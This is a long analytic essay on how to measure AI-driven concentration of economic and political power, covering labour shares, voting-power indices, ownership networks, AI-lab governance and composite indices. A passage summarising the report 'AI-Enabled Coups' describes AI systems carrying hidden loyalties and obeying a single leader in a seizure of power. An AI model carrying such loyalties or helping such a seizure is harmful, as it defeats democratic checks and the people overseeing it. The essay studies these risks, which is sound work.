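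The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the richest tenth of the world's population own three quarters of all wealth and the poorer half own 2 percent. The richest 0.001 percent, fewer than 60,000 people, held almost 4 percent of wealth in 1995 and hold over 6 percent now. Most of that increase came before generative AI existed, so a measure of AI's effect would have to show a departure from the existing upward trend.

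### How automation would shift income to owners

Cheaper machines can raise or lower the capital share, depending on how easily they replace people. Suppose a firm spends $60 on workers for every $40 on machines, and AI halves the price of machine work. If machines can do most of what the workers do, the firm might use three times as much machine work and a third less labour. It then spends $60 on machines and $40 on workers, so the capital share rises from 40 to 60 percent. If machines are useful only alongside workers, the firm might use a fifth more machine work and keep all its staff. It then spends $24 on machines and $60 on workers, so the capital share falls to 29 percent.

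In the first case, AI substitutes for labour, and income moves to whoever owns the machines. That matters for concentration because capital is distributed much more unequally than the ability to work. The richest 1 percent of American households own more than half of all shares held by households, and the richest tenth own over 87 percent, according to McGeever's *Move over real estate, Wall St now drives US spending*.

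A simple formula connects the capital share to the income of the rich. If c is the capital share, K the top 1 percent's share of capital income and L its share of labour income, then its share of all income is:

T = K × c + L × (1 − c)

Suppose the top 1 percent receive 35 percent of capital income and 10 percent of labour income. With a capital share of 40 percent, they receive 14 points from capital and 6 from labour, or 20 percent of all income. The table shows what happens as automation proceeds (all figures are percentages):

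| | Capital share | Top 1%'s part of capital income | Top 1%'s part of all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 35 | 20 |
| Much more automation | 80 | 35 | 30 |
| No human labour at all | 100 | 35 | 35 |
| Much more automation and narrower ownership | 80 | 50 | 42 |

Doubling the capital share raises the top group's income share by half. But if ownership stays as it is, even complete automation cannot push the group's income share above 35 percent, which is unequal but well short of a few people owning everything. The group's share can exceed 35 percent only if ownership becomes more concentrated, as in the last row.

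The formula also leaves out total income. If output triples from 100 units to 300 while the capital share rises from 40 to 80 percent, total wages stay at 60 units. The combined income of the other 99 percent of people rises from 80 units to 210, but all of that gain comes from capital, so a worker who owns no capital gets none of it unless the state taxes and redistributes.

Whether AI will substitute for labour on this scale is disputed. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* that new technology raised wages only under certain conditions, such as when it made workers more useful or when they could bargain and strike. Earlier waves of automation also created new kinds of work, and none ended in mass unemployment. Carvalho (2025) replies in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that earlier machines took over heavy manual work, which people were never especially good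 at, and displaced workers moved to jobs that needed more thought. Carvalho argues that because AI takes over the thinking, workers may have no better job to move to.

People might still do some work because customers want a person to do it, as with care or ministry, or because the law requires one. If people become much richer and spend most of the extra money on such work, the labour share might not fall much even though AI can do almost everything else.

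Recent figures do not settle whether AI is lowering the US labour share. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the share's long decline to weaker unions and to factory jobs that moved abroad. On the national-accounts measure, employees' share fell by 1.3 points between 2021 and 2022, when ChatGPT had barely come out, and by only 0.8 points over the next three years. It then fell by 1.3 points between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. AI may have caused some of this latest drop, but not necessarily by replacing workers. Companies that sell chips and cloud services have made large profits from the boom in AI investment, and those profits lower the labour share even if every worker keeps their job.

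### Carvalho's route to extreme concentration

Carvalho describes how ownership could become more concentrated. He considers this a tail risk, an outcome that is unlikely but bad enough to plan for. In his scenario, governments that want economic growth and fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help to finance them, protect the leading ones from competition, and guard their models as military secrets. The state and a few companies end up in a partnership that operates outside much of ordinary economic law.

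These companies could then absorb other industries, in what Carvalho calls an "AI black hole". For example, government backing lets AI companies borrow more cheaply than their rivals, so they can outbid them to buy energy suppliers, chip makers and software firms.

The other way is what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose an insurer pays its claims staff $10 million a year and replaces them with an AI service that costs $2 million. Once the staff have gone and the insurer has rebuilt its procedures around the AI, the supplier can raise the price towards $10 million. The insurer will still pay, because hiring and training new staff would cost more. The insurer remains legally independent, but most of the gain from automation now goes to the supplier.

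Hold-up works only if the insurer cannot switch to another supplier. At present it usually can, because several developers offer models of similar quality, and use of frontier models is the least concentrated layer of the AI supply chain. Carvalho accepts that the danger shrinks if advanced AI is cheap to develop and run, and thought this had become more likely after China's DeepSeek released a capable low-cost model in January 2025. Profits might then go to companies that build applications on top of the models, much as Google and Facebook earned more from the internet than the firms that supplied its equipment. But he adds that a government could end this competition by citing national security to restrict who may develop advanced AI.

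Carvalho also makes an argument that applies even if no company dominates the market. European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries accepted wider voting rights and welfare states partly because strikes and revolts would have stopped production, and partly because they needed healthy, educated workers. If AI and robots do the work, elites lose both reasons. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about governments, which today have a financial interest in keeping citizens well enough to work and pay taxes.

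This part of the argument suggests a different use for the labour share, as a rough indicator of how much the economy still depends on ordinary people. It is only a rough one, for the same reason that gallium's tiny share of the cost of a chip says little about its supplier's power. If workers received 5 percent of income but could still halt production by staying at home, they would have a great deal of bargaining power. If they received 50 percent for work that machines could take over next week, they would have much less. (The labour share also omits what a worker gives up to an employer besides the product of the work, which was Macpherson's concern.)

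Carvalho also describes a future in which income statistics would fail altogether as indicators of power. Today a family that owns a car factory sells cars and spends the profit on food, cleaners and gardeners. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house. The family would no longer sell anything, pay wages or owe much tax. National accounts rely heavily on market transactions, so measured output and capital income could fall while the family became less dependent on everyone else.

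The argument is less convincing about outcomes than about motives. Elites who no longer need workers have a reason to stop supporting democracy, but citizens would still have votes, and owners of AI companies would have rivals with reasons to resist them. Carvalho thinks these defences might hold if governments strengthen them in time, and proposes a competition policy that limits economic control even where it does not raise consumer prices.

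### Converting wealth into political influence

Money is a base of power in Dahl's sense. Carvalho lists lobbying, patronage and persuasion as ways to influence politics with it, and adds two that are more particular to AI. If wages shrink, governments will have to collect more of their revenue from AI companies, which can then bargain over how the state spends it. A company that controls the best models can also threaten to withhold them from its opponents, or give its opponents worse ones, which would be hard to prove.

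There is good evidence on who makes political donations. The World Inequality Lab reports that the richest tenth of citizens provide the majority of political donations in France and South Korea. This shows that the rich spend more on politics, but not that their spending has any effect. To show that donors have power over politicians in Dahl's sense, a researcher has to compare how politicians act when they know about a donation and when they do not.

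Joshua Kalla and David Broockman made this comparison in an experiment reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, who had all donated to campaigns. It told some offices that these people were donors, and described them to the others only as constituents. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when the office knew about the donations. Because the offices were assigned at random, the difference between the two rates directly estimates Dahl's M. The estimate is narrow, though, because it covers access to officials and not how they vote.

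Evidence on policy itself is broader but harder to interpret. Martin Gilens's *Affluence and Influence* (2012), which Carvalho cites, compared the preferences of Americans at different income levels on well over a thousand proposed policy changes with what the government then did. Where the well-off and the middle class disagreed, policy tended to follow the well-off and had almost no relation to what the middle class wanted. Critics have replied that the two groups agree on most questions, so the middle class often gets what it wants too. The well-off in this study are people around the ninetieth percentile of income, because opinion surveys reach too few of the very rich. The study therefore cannot show whether a thousand billionaires have more influence than several million doctors, lawyers and managers.

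Wealth is difficult to use as a measure of concentrated power mainly because the political influence it can buy varies so much. A country that caps donations and funds parties publicly may have the same top wealth share as one that does neither, yet its billionaires will have fewer ways to influence elections. The influence that money buys can also change within one country when a court strikes down a spending limit, even if nobody gets richer. A top wealth share could indicate political power only alongside some account of what money can buy in that country at that time.

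### Share prices and command over companies

Wealth statistics value shares at their market price, so the wealth of the rich can change greatly in a few months. The net worth of the top 1 percent fell from $55.4 trillion to $55.0 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. In the second quarter, rising share prices added $10.7 trillion to American households' wealth, McGeever reports. The top 1 percent own more than half of household shares, so they gained over $5 trillion, about a tenth of their net worth, in three months. Their power over other people is unlikely to have grown by anything like a tenth in that time.

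The PHLX index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). If a founder owned 10 percent of a $400 billion chip company before such a fall, the stake would drop from $40 billion to $30 billion, but it would still be 10 percent of the company, with the same votes. The company would have the same designs, engineers and customers, and the founder could give the same orders.

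The same calculation works for the top 1 percent as a group. Shares make up about a third of household assets. If all share prices fell by a fifth, and the top 1 percent held half of the shares, their part of total wealth would drop from 32.5 to about 31.2 percent. That is almost exactly its level in mid-2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. The fall in prices would reverse a year's increase in measured concentration even if no company changed owners.

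Share prices still matter for some kinds of power. After the fall, the founder has $10 billion less to spend on newspapers, campaigns or rival companies. A founder who has borrowed against the shares may have to sell some of them and lose the votes they carry. A long slump can also stop a company from raising money for its next data centre. But owners' control over a company depends on how many votes they hold and who else can overrule them.

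## Indicators of control over decisions

A member's share of the votes can differ from their share of the power, as the earlier example of four voters showed. Vote counts are therefore an imperfect measure of control, though they seem the easiest to get because companies and parliaments usually publish how many votes each member has.

### Voting power and the Banzhaf index

The *Banzhaf index* measures how often a voter is decisive. The American lawyer John Banzhaf introduced it in 1965, nearly twenty years after the geneticist Lionel Penrose published the same idea. The calculation starts with a list of every group of voters that has enough votes to win. A member is critical to a group if the group would lose without them. A voter's index is the number of groups to which they are critical, divided by the total of those numbers for all voters.

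Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 percent of the votes, and a proposal needs 51 percent to pass. Three groups can win:

| Winning group | Votes (percent) | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | only the holder of 50 |

The largest shareholder is critical three times and the others once each, so their power is 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The shareholder with 49 percent has no more power than the one with 1 percent, because neither can win without the largest shareholder, who can win with either of them.

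Shapley and Shubik's index gives these shareholders 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Its results differ from Banzhaf's because Shapley and Shubik count the orders in which voters could join a group, while Banzhaf counts each group once, as *Power and Control in Complex Networks* explains. For the four voters with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the two indices give the same values.

The Banzhaf index also has a raw form, for n voters:

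β = (number of groups to which the voter is critical) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

The divisor is the number of ways the other voters can split between yes and no, which is four here, so the raw values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Each of these is Dahl's M for a vote in which everyone else decides by coin toss. If the 1 percent shareholder votes yes, the proposal passes whenever the largest shareholder also votes yes, which happens half the time. If the 1 percent shareholder votes no, the proposal passes only if both of the others vote yes, which happens a quarter of the time. The difference between these two probabilities is the 1 percent shareholder's M of 1/4.

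Real voters have allies and opinions, and theorists disagree about whether anyone can define voting power without considering what the voters want. The index also depends heavily on the exact rule for winning. Banzhaf used it to criticise the governing board of Nassau County, New York, whose six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. The county required 19 votes to win, so the two largest members together were one vote short, and any of the three smallest could supply it. Banzhaf thought 16 votes were enough. Under that rule, any two of the three largest members could win on their own, and the three smallest would have no power.

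### Control through chains of ownership

Votes in one company can give a shareholder control of others, because companies own shares in each other. In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) calculated who controlled the world's transnational companies in 2007.

Vitali and colleagues' main method assumes that a shareholder with more than half of a company controls all of it. Suppose an investor owns 60 percent of company A, which has revenue of $50 million, and A owns 60 percent of company B, which has revenue of $100 million. The investor effectively owns 60 percent of A and 36 percent of B, which corresponds to $66 million of revenue. But the investor decides what A does, and A decides what B does, so the investor controls all $150 million. When companies own shares in each other in a circle, a simple calculation counts the same revenue several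 times, so Vitali and colleagues developed a correction.

"The Network of Global Corporate Control" starts with 43,060 transnational companies and follows every chain of ownership that leads to or from them, which produces a network of 600,508 companies and shareholders. Only 737 shareholders held 80 percent of the control over the transnational companies' revenue. The top shareholders had about ten times as much control as their wealth alone would suggest. A core of 147 companies, three quarters of them financial firms, held nearly 40 percent of the control and had almost full control over each other.

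Vitali and colleagues knew of no study that showed whether the core had ever acted together. They also noted that, according to some theories, financial institutions do not buy shares to control companies, although there is evidence that some do. They concluded only that the top shareholders are in a position to exert considerable control. Their result therefore describes a base of power, and one would need to know how the shareholders vote to say how much power they exercise. *The architecture of power*, which covers 2007 to 2012, describes growing concentration among large institutional investors, especially passive funds, which buy shares in every company in an index.

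The majority rule handles such funds poorly, because it assigns no control to a fund that owns 8 percent of a thousand companies. Vitali and colleagues also tried rules that gave minority shareholders some control, and still found high concentration. *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2020) instead applies Shapley and Shubik's approach to 49 million companies and 69 million shareholders. For each company, a computer draws a random order of shareholders, and the decisive one gets control of the company and anything that company controls. The index measures how often each shareholder ends up in ultimate control over many repetitions. If one investor has 30 percent of a company and thousands of tiny investors share the rest, the large investor is decisive in about 43 percent of the orders.

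This index gives all the control to whoever is at the top of a chain, and none to the companies in between. Such intermediaries are common. Rungi, Morrison and Pammolli (2017) found that 54 percent of foreign subsidiaries had one between them and their parent. *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2023) gives intermediaries part of the control that passes through them. By this measure, the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have exceptional influence, because they stand between pension funds and many companies. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (Pannone, Abeltino and colleagues, 2026) applies both approaches to the Italian bank UniCredit and the energy company Enel. It finds that the ultimate owners rarely exercised control alone, and that a small set of connected intermediaries also mattered.

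### Who controls the leading AI developers

At the leading AI developers, special shares and trusts separate control from ownership even further. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders control Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The ordinary shares together have the other 49.9 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. On the Banzhaf index, Founder LLC has all the power over these matters. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC and a majority decides, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports.

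Anthropic's HHI therefore depends on what one counts. If many small investors share the 49.9 percent, the HHI of votes is about 2,500. The HHI of voting power is 10,000 if Founder LLC counts as one holder, and about 1,430 if the seven founders count separately.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. If its four directors vote together, they can outvote the rest of the board. But the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and the founders helped select the first trustees.

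Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules class Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some requirements for independent oversight. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, a co-founder, on the committee that nominates directors. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. Replacing a majority of the board would then normally require winning two elections.

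The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation owns 26 percent of the company but appoints and removes every director. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) reports that the foundation could sell that stake and still control the board through a special share. The foundation's safety committee can block a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee steps in, chief executive Sam Altman or his designee makes the final decision.

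Whitehead points out in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that many people sit on both the OpenAI foundation's board and the company's. Counting boards would give two bodies that can check each other, but the overlap leaves far fewer independent decision-makers than two separate boards would have. OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap, and the head of the safety committee sits only on the foundation's board.

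Before SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public, Elon Musk controlled about 85 percent of its votes, mostly through shares with ten votes each, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Shareholders with less than 3 percent of the stock between them cannot sue the company, and an arbitration rule prevents class actions. On the Banzhaf index, Musk's 85 percent and Founder LLC's 50.1 percent both give complete power over ordinary shareholder votes. However, Musk can act alone, while at least four of Anthropic's founders have to agree.

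The events at OpenAI in November 2023 show the limits of these measures. The board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later, after most of the staff had threatened to leave and investors had pressed for his return, he had the job back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Any index of voting power would have given the board full control over who ran the company. In practice the board also needed the staff, who had no votes. If AI systems had been doing most of the staff's work, their threat to leave would have put less pressure on the board.

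### How many people a ruler needs

Governments also depend on cooperation, and selectorate theory is an attempt to describe how much. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy and a few hundred officers, officials and relatives in a dictatorship.

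The theory predicts that leaders with small coalitions will reward their supporters directly, and that leaders with large ones will spend more on things that benefit everyone. Suppose a government can spend $100 million either on hospitals that are worth $500 to each citizen or on payments to its coalition. If the coalition has 500,000 members, the payments come to only $200 each, so members prefer the hospitals. With 5,000 members, they prefer the payments, which are then $20,000 each. The preference switches at 200,000 members, when the payments are also worth $500 each.

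AI could make coalitions smaller. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might use AI to seize a state. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that armed forces and others then adopt. A few people could also keep the most powerful AI capabilities to themselves, such as those for cyberattacks or weapons design, and use them against everyone else.

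The number of people needed to carry out an illegal order affects how likely it is to be carried out. If it takes 100 people, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them comply is only 37 percent. If it takes 5 people, the chance is 95 percent. Real refusals are not independent, because soldiers watch each other and tend to join the side they expect to win. A coup can therefore succeed with few active supporters if everyone else believes it will succeed, or collapse as soon as one unit visibly refuses.

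Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a related argument about money in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence without any sudden seizure of power. States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less, and a state that lives on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. Norway is a counterexample. A commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* noted that it was already a rich democracy when it began earning a lot from oil, and did not become noticeably more authoritarian. The commenter acknowledged that this is a single case, and that oil is far less than 95 percent of Norway's economy.

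Because no one can directly count the members of a winning coalition, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors estimated its relative size from four features of a country's government: whether it is civilian, whether leaders gain office through competition, whether the position is open to people outside a ruling family, and whether political participation is competitive. Each feature present adds 0.25 to a score between 0 and 1.

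This score would probably miss the kind of change that the Forethought report describes. A democracy could replace half its army with AI systems and keep its score of 1, because its elections would be the same. The score reflects how many supporters a leader needs to win office lawfully, whereas a coup depends on how many people it takes to hold power by force. For that second number, an observer could look for more direct evidence:

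- how many people have to approve an order before an armed AI system acts on it;
- what share of police, military and administrative work still needs a person who could refuse;
- whether independent experts can inspect these systems for hidden loyalties;
- how many separate institutions can use the most capable models.

Much of this evidence is secret, and the count can be misleading. Fewer soldiers may mean more dependence on the engineers who maintain the systems, or on a foreign supplier of chips. They then belong to the coalition, even if they do not appear on any organisation chart.

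### Checks and balances

A ruler with a small coalition may still face courts, rivals and a free press. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* sorts these checks on power into three kinds. Formal checks include laws and elections. Checks on hard power exist because wealth, military force and the ability to earn a living are spread among many people. Soft checks include access to information and the tendency of true claims to be more convincing than false ones.

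AI could weaken each of these checks in a different way. Companies might change faster than elections or regulators can respond, automation could concentrate wealth and force, and persuasive AI systems might spread before people have learned to resist them. Hadshar is mainly concerned that losing one check makes it easier to remove the others. Suppose three checks each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 percent. But if the first failure raises the chance of the second to 50 percent, and those two together raise the chance of the third to 80 percent, the chance that all three fail is 4 percent. An average score for the three checks would not show this difference.

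The best-developed way to measure formal checks comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. Some of its questions are factual, such as whether a country has a second legislative chamber. Others require judgement, such as whether the government obeys court rulings it dislikes, or whether the legislature would investigate illegal acts by the executive. V-Dem asks several experts on each country to answer the judgement questions on fixed scales for each year, and combines their answers into indices of how far courts and legislatures constrain the executive.

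V-Dem does more than average the answers, because experts can agree about a country and still choose different ratings. Its statistical model assumes that each country has a true level, z, and that each expert has personal thresholds for the points on the scale. In simplified form, the probability that an expert chooses rating k or lower is:

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − β × z)

Here τₖ is the expert's threshold for going above k, β is the expert's reliability, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a country's level is 0.5 and two experts each have a reliability of 1. A strict expert with a threshold of 1 for the top rating chooses it 31 percent of the time, while a lenient expert with a threshold of 0 chooses it 69 percent of the time. To tell strict experts from lenient ones, V-Dem has some experts rate several countries and asks experts to rate short descriptions of invented countries.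 It also publishes an uncertainty range for each score.

The method cannot correct an error that most experts share. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of the global decline in democracy that expert ratings had recorded. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that objective indicators miss subtler methods, such as pressure on judges and journalists. Both concerns apply even more strongly to AI, because experts have read many alarming predictions about it and much of its use in government is hard to observe.

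V-Dem could add questions about AI, such as whether a legislative committee can in practice find out why an official followed an AI system's recommendation. But V-Dem scores countries, so it would not score OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust, which may be among the few checks on what the companies do with their most capable models.

### The indicators in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues propose a broader set of indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Researchers have measured some of them, although often only in part:

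| Proposed indicator | Existing measurements |
|---|---|
| Workers' share of GDP | long-running official statistics |
| AI's share of GDP | no standard measure |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | apparently none |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | apparently none |
| Share of widely consumed content that AI makes | estimates for some kinds of text |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | surveys, mainly of numbers |
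| AI's ability to persuade people | experiments |
| Complexity of legislation | studies of some countries |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security | scattered cases |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | partial measures, such as V-Dem's |

Kulveit and colleagues want AI's share of GDP to be a separate category from both labour and capital. National accounts have no such category, and it is not obvious how to create one. In the earlier example, an insurer replaces $10 million of claims staff with a $2 million AI service. In the accounts, the $2 million becomes wages and profits at the AI company and its suppliers, and the $8 million saving becomes profit for the insurer. One could value AI's contribution at $2 million, the price of the service, or at $10 million, what the same work used to cost. As AI gets cheaper, the first figure could fall even while AI does more of the work.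 Spending on data centres, which people often quote as AI's contribution to growth, measures how much companies invest in AI rather than how much work AI does.

The cultural indicators have received more attention. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had helped write about 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases and 14 percent in United Nations press releases by late 2024. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, 72 percent of teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. A British government study found that AI models were more persuasive in ordinary conversations than expert canvassers were.

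These figures measure the spread of AI better than they measure any loss of human control. A press release counts as AI-assisted whether the press officer dictates every point and lets AI polish the sentences or approves whatever the AI suggests, but the officer loses little influence over the message in the first case and more in the second. The share of text is also a poor guide to the share of attention, since most press releases have few readers.

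Legal complexity is an even less direct sign of lost control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest it as an indicator of whether people can understand the law. But Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues found in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020) that federal legislation in the United States and Germany grew substantially between 1994 and 2018, before AI could draft statutes. AI might also make a long statute easier for citizens to understand, although they would then depend on the AI's summary.

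The indicators closest to power are missing, namely how many decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Companies have little reason to publish these figures, and it is often unclear who made a decision. If an AI system shortlists three of two hundred suppliers and a manager picks one, the company will record a human decision, although the system rejected 197 suppliers.

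### When AI advice settles the decision

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue and politicians still sign the laws, but rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Every indicator of formal authority could then stay the same while control moved elsewhere. In a council of five members with equal votes, each member has a fifth of the power on the Banzhaf index. If three of them always follow the same AI system, whoever determines that system's advice can win every vote, despite having no power on the index.

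How often officials follow AI advice does not measure its influence, because they might have made the same choices without it. Suppose two ministers each receive AI advice on 100 decisions and follow it 95 times. The first would have made the same choice anyway in 90 of those cases, so the advice changed 5 decisions. The second would have made the same choice in 50, so the advice changed 45. The first minister's AI system resembles Dahl's man on the street corner, who "commands" drivers to do what they were going to do anyway.

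A researcher could estimate Dahl's M for the advice by giving comparable officials the same file with opposite recommendations, assigned at random, and comparing their decisions. Doing this with real decisions about benefits or prison sentences would be irresponsible, but governments could do it in training exercises. The results might overstate officials' independence, since people who know they are in an exercise may check the advice more carefully than they would on a busy day.

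A large M is not always bad, since a minister who follows good advice may achieve more of what voters elected the minister to do. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence as an open research question. One useful test would be to include some recommendations that clearly conflict with an official's stated aims and count how many the official rejects. An official who follows the good advice and rejects the bad is still in control, but if the official accepts both, control has passed to whoever can change the advice, which could be the department that runs the system, the company that trained it or someone who has tampered with it.

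## Combining indicators: the AI Power Disparity Index

Hardware, wealth and voting rights each describe part of an actor's power. A composite index weights and combines such indicators into one score or profile. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that would track how AI shifts power between companies, governments, universities and the public. The paper describes the index's design but reports no scores.

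### Power between pairs of actors

The AI Power Disparity Index measures power between pairs of actors, and treats A's power over B and B's power over A as separate relations. Kim and colleagues think it is futile to look for a single number that describes an actor's power over everyone else. An AI company, for example, may have great influence over a university laboratory that depends on its grants and very little over a tax authority.

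Each relation gets a vector, or list, of six entries. Four come from Dahl, and later theorists such as the economist John Harsanyi added the two costs. For example, suppose an AI company offers a university's computer science department $5 million and free use of its best model if the department studies how to make AI agents cheaper to run.

| Entry | What it records | The company's power over the university |
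|---|---|---|
| Bases | resources A can draw on | money, computing hardware, data, AI models, expert staff |
| Means | ways A uses those resources on B | grants, access to models, job offers to professors |
| Scope | the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect | research topics, hiring, teaching |
| Degree | how far A changes the probability of each response | the chance of the project rises from 0.2 to 0.7, so the degree is 0.5 |
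| Cost to A | what the attempt costs A | $5 million, computing time and some staff time |
| Cost to B | what the attempt costs B | researchers' time that would have gone to other projects |

Kim and colleagues also mention domain, the number of actors subject to A's power. It needs no separate entry because one can find it by counting the relations.

Degree is what Dahl calls the amount of power, M, and each response in the scope has its own degree. The grant might raise the chance of the new project by 0.5, raise the chance that the department stops criticising the company by 0.05, and leave the department's teaching unchanged. Anyone who wants a single figure even for degree has to decide how much silence about the company matters compared with a research project.

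The cost to B is ambiguous. The paper's text defines it as the cost of complying with A's demands, while the caption to its diagram defines it as the cost of refusing them. In the example, the cost of complying is the department's researchers' time, and the cost of refusing is $5 million and a good model. A high cost of either kind could be a sign of power, since it takes power to get someone to make a large sacrifice, and someone who would lose too much by refusing has little choice. But the two costs are different quantities, so the index would need to include a specified one or both.

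The definition of power also leaves out some effects that the paper seems to want to include. Kim and colleagues count an effect as power only if it goes in the direction the powerful actor wants. Yet they list self-harm after using an AI model among the things that technology companies' power can lead people to do, and presumably no company wants that. Similarly, if a university rewrites all its examinations because students use chatbots to cheat, AI companies have changed what the university does but, on this definition, have not exercised power over it.

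The university has power over the company too. It trains the company's future researchers, and its professors help decide which papers get published and which problems researchers in the field consider important. A disparity is presumably some difference between the two vectors, but Kim and colleagues give no formula for it.

### Actor groups and expert consultation

Kim and colleagues start with four groups of actors:

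- academia, which trains AI experts and evaluates AI systems;
- civil society, meaning the general public and the organisations that represent it, which can audit AI systems, campaign and sue;
- the technology sector, which has the money, data, hardware and models;
- government, which regulates AI, buys it and funds research.

Four groups have 12 relations between them, with six entries each, for a total of 72 entries. Kim and colleagues accept that the groups are not uniform, and suggest that the final index could divide the technology sector into ten actors. That would make 13 actors, 156 relations and 936 entries, many of them with several indicators. Measuring concentration requires this extra work, because an index of four groups would give the same result whether one company or a thousand held the technology sector's power.

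Their first impression is that the largest disparities are between the technology sector and everyone else, and that the technology sector is gaining. They cite cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of highly capable models. All three are changes in the bases of power. Growing investment does favour companies, but cheaper hardware and widely available models could also help universities and governments, so these trends do not show who has gained power over whom.

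Kim and colleagues recommend settling the details with the Delphi method, which consults experts over several rounds. Participants answer anonymously, the organisers summarise the answers and the level of support for each idea, and participants can revise their views in the next round. Anonymity is especially useful here because the participants have power over each other. Without it, a campaigner may hesitate to contradict a famous professor, or a professor to contradict a company that funds the laboratory.

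The organisers would first recruit experts through their own contacts and ask those experts to suggest others. Because this tends to produce a panel of like-minded people, they would then look for missing groups, such as small companies, through open calls and professional bodies. The consultation itself has these stages:

1. In round 0, participants discuss openly what such an index should measure and whether the approach is feasible.
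2. In round 1, they answer specific questions about which actors and dimensions to include, which indicators and data to use, how to handle missing data, whether scores are comparable, and who should publish the results.
3. Further rounds repeat the process with a summary of the previous answers, until the answers stop changing much.
4. The organisers draft the index and show it to the participants before publishing it.

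Answers can be stable without being correct or unanimous. A panel may settle into two camps, and the organisers would then have to choose between them. Companies would also help choose the indicators used to measure their own power. Anonymity is hard to preserve in the interviews and focus groups that Kim and colleagues recommend alongside written surveys.

Large Delphi studies on AI are feasible, as the study of 272 experts mentioned earlier shows. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts placed the centralisation of power among the five risks with the most severe expected harms over the next five years. But they were estimating risks from an existing list, which is easier than agreeing on what power consists of and how to measure it.

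The finished index would have three outputs: a profile of each actor's power over all the others, a set of numbers for each relation, and a written report on what the numbers leave out. Kim and colleagues follow a handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that divides building an index into ten steps. Their paper covers the first, the theoretical framework. Later steps include choosing data, weighting it and testing the result. Nobody appears to have published scores since the paper came out.

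Some related work has gone further on narrower questions. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) introduces an AI Pluralism Index and gives pilot scores for AI providers, but the index measures how far the people affected by AI can influence its design and use. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) uses questionnaires to assess the ways people try to steer AI governance, and reports the results in words, such as describing regulators as "lacking in purview". The supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues also sorts organisations into types, including companies, government bodies and nonprofits. It could supply evidence for bases and means, such as which companies fund which universities, but it does not show what the universities would have done without the money.

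### Weights and averages

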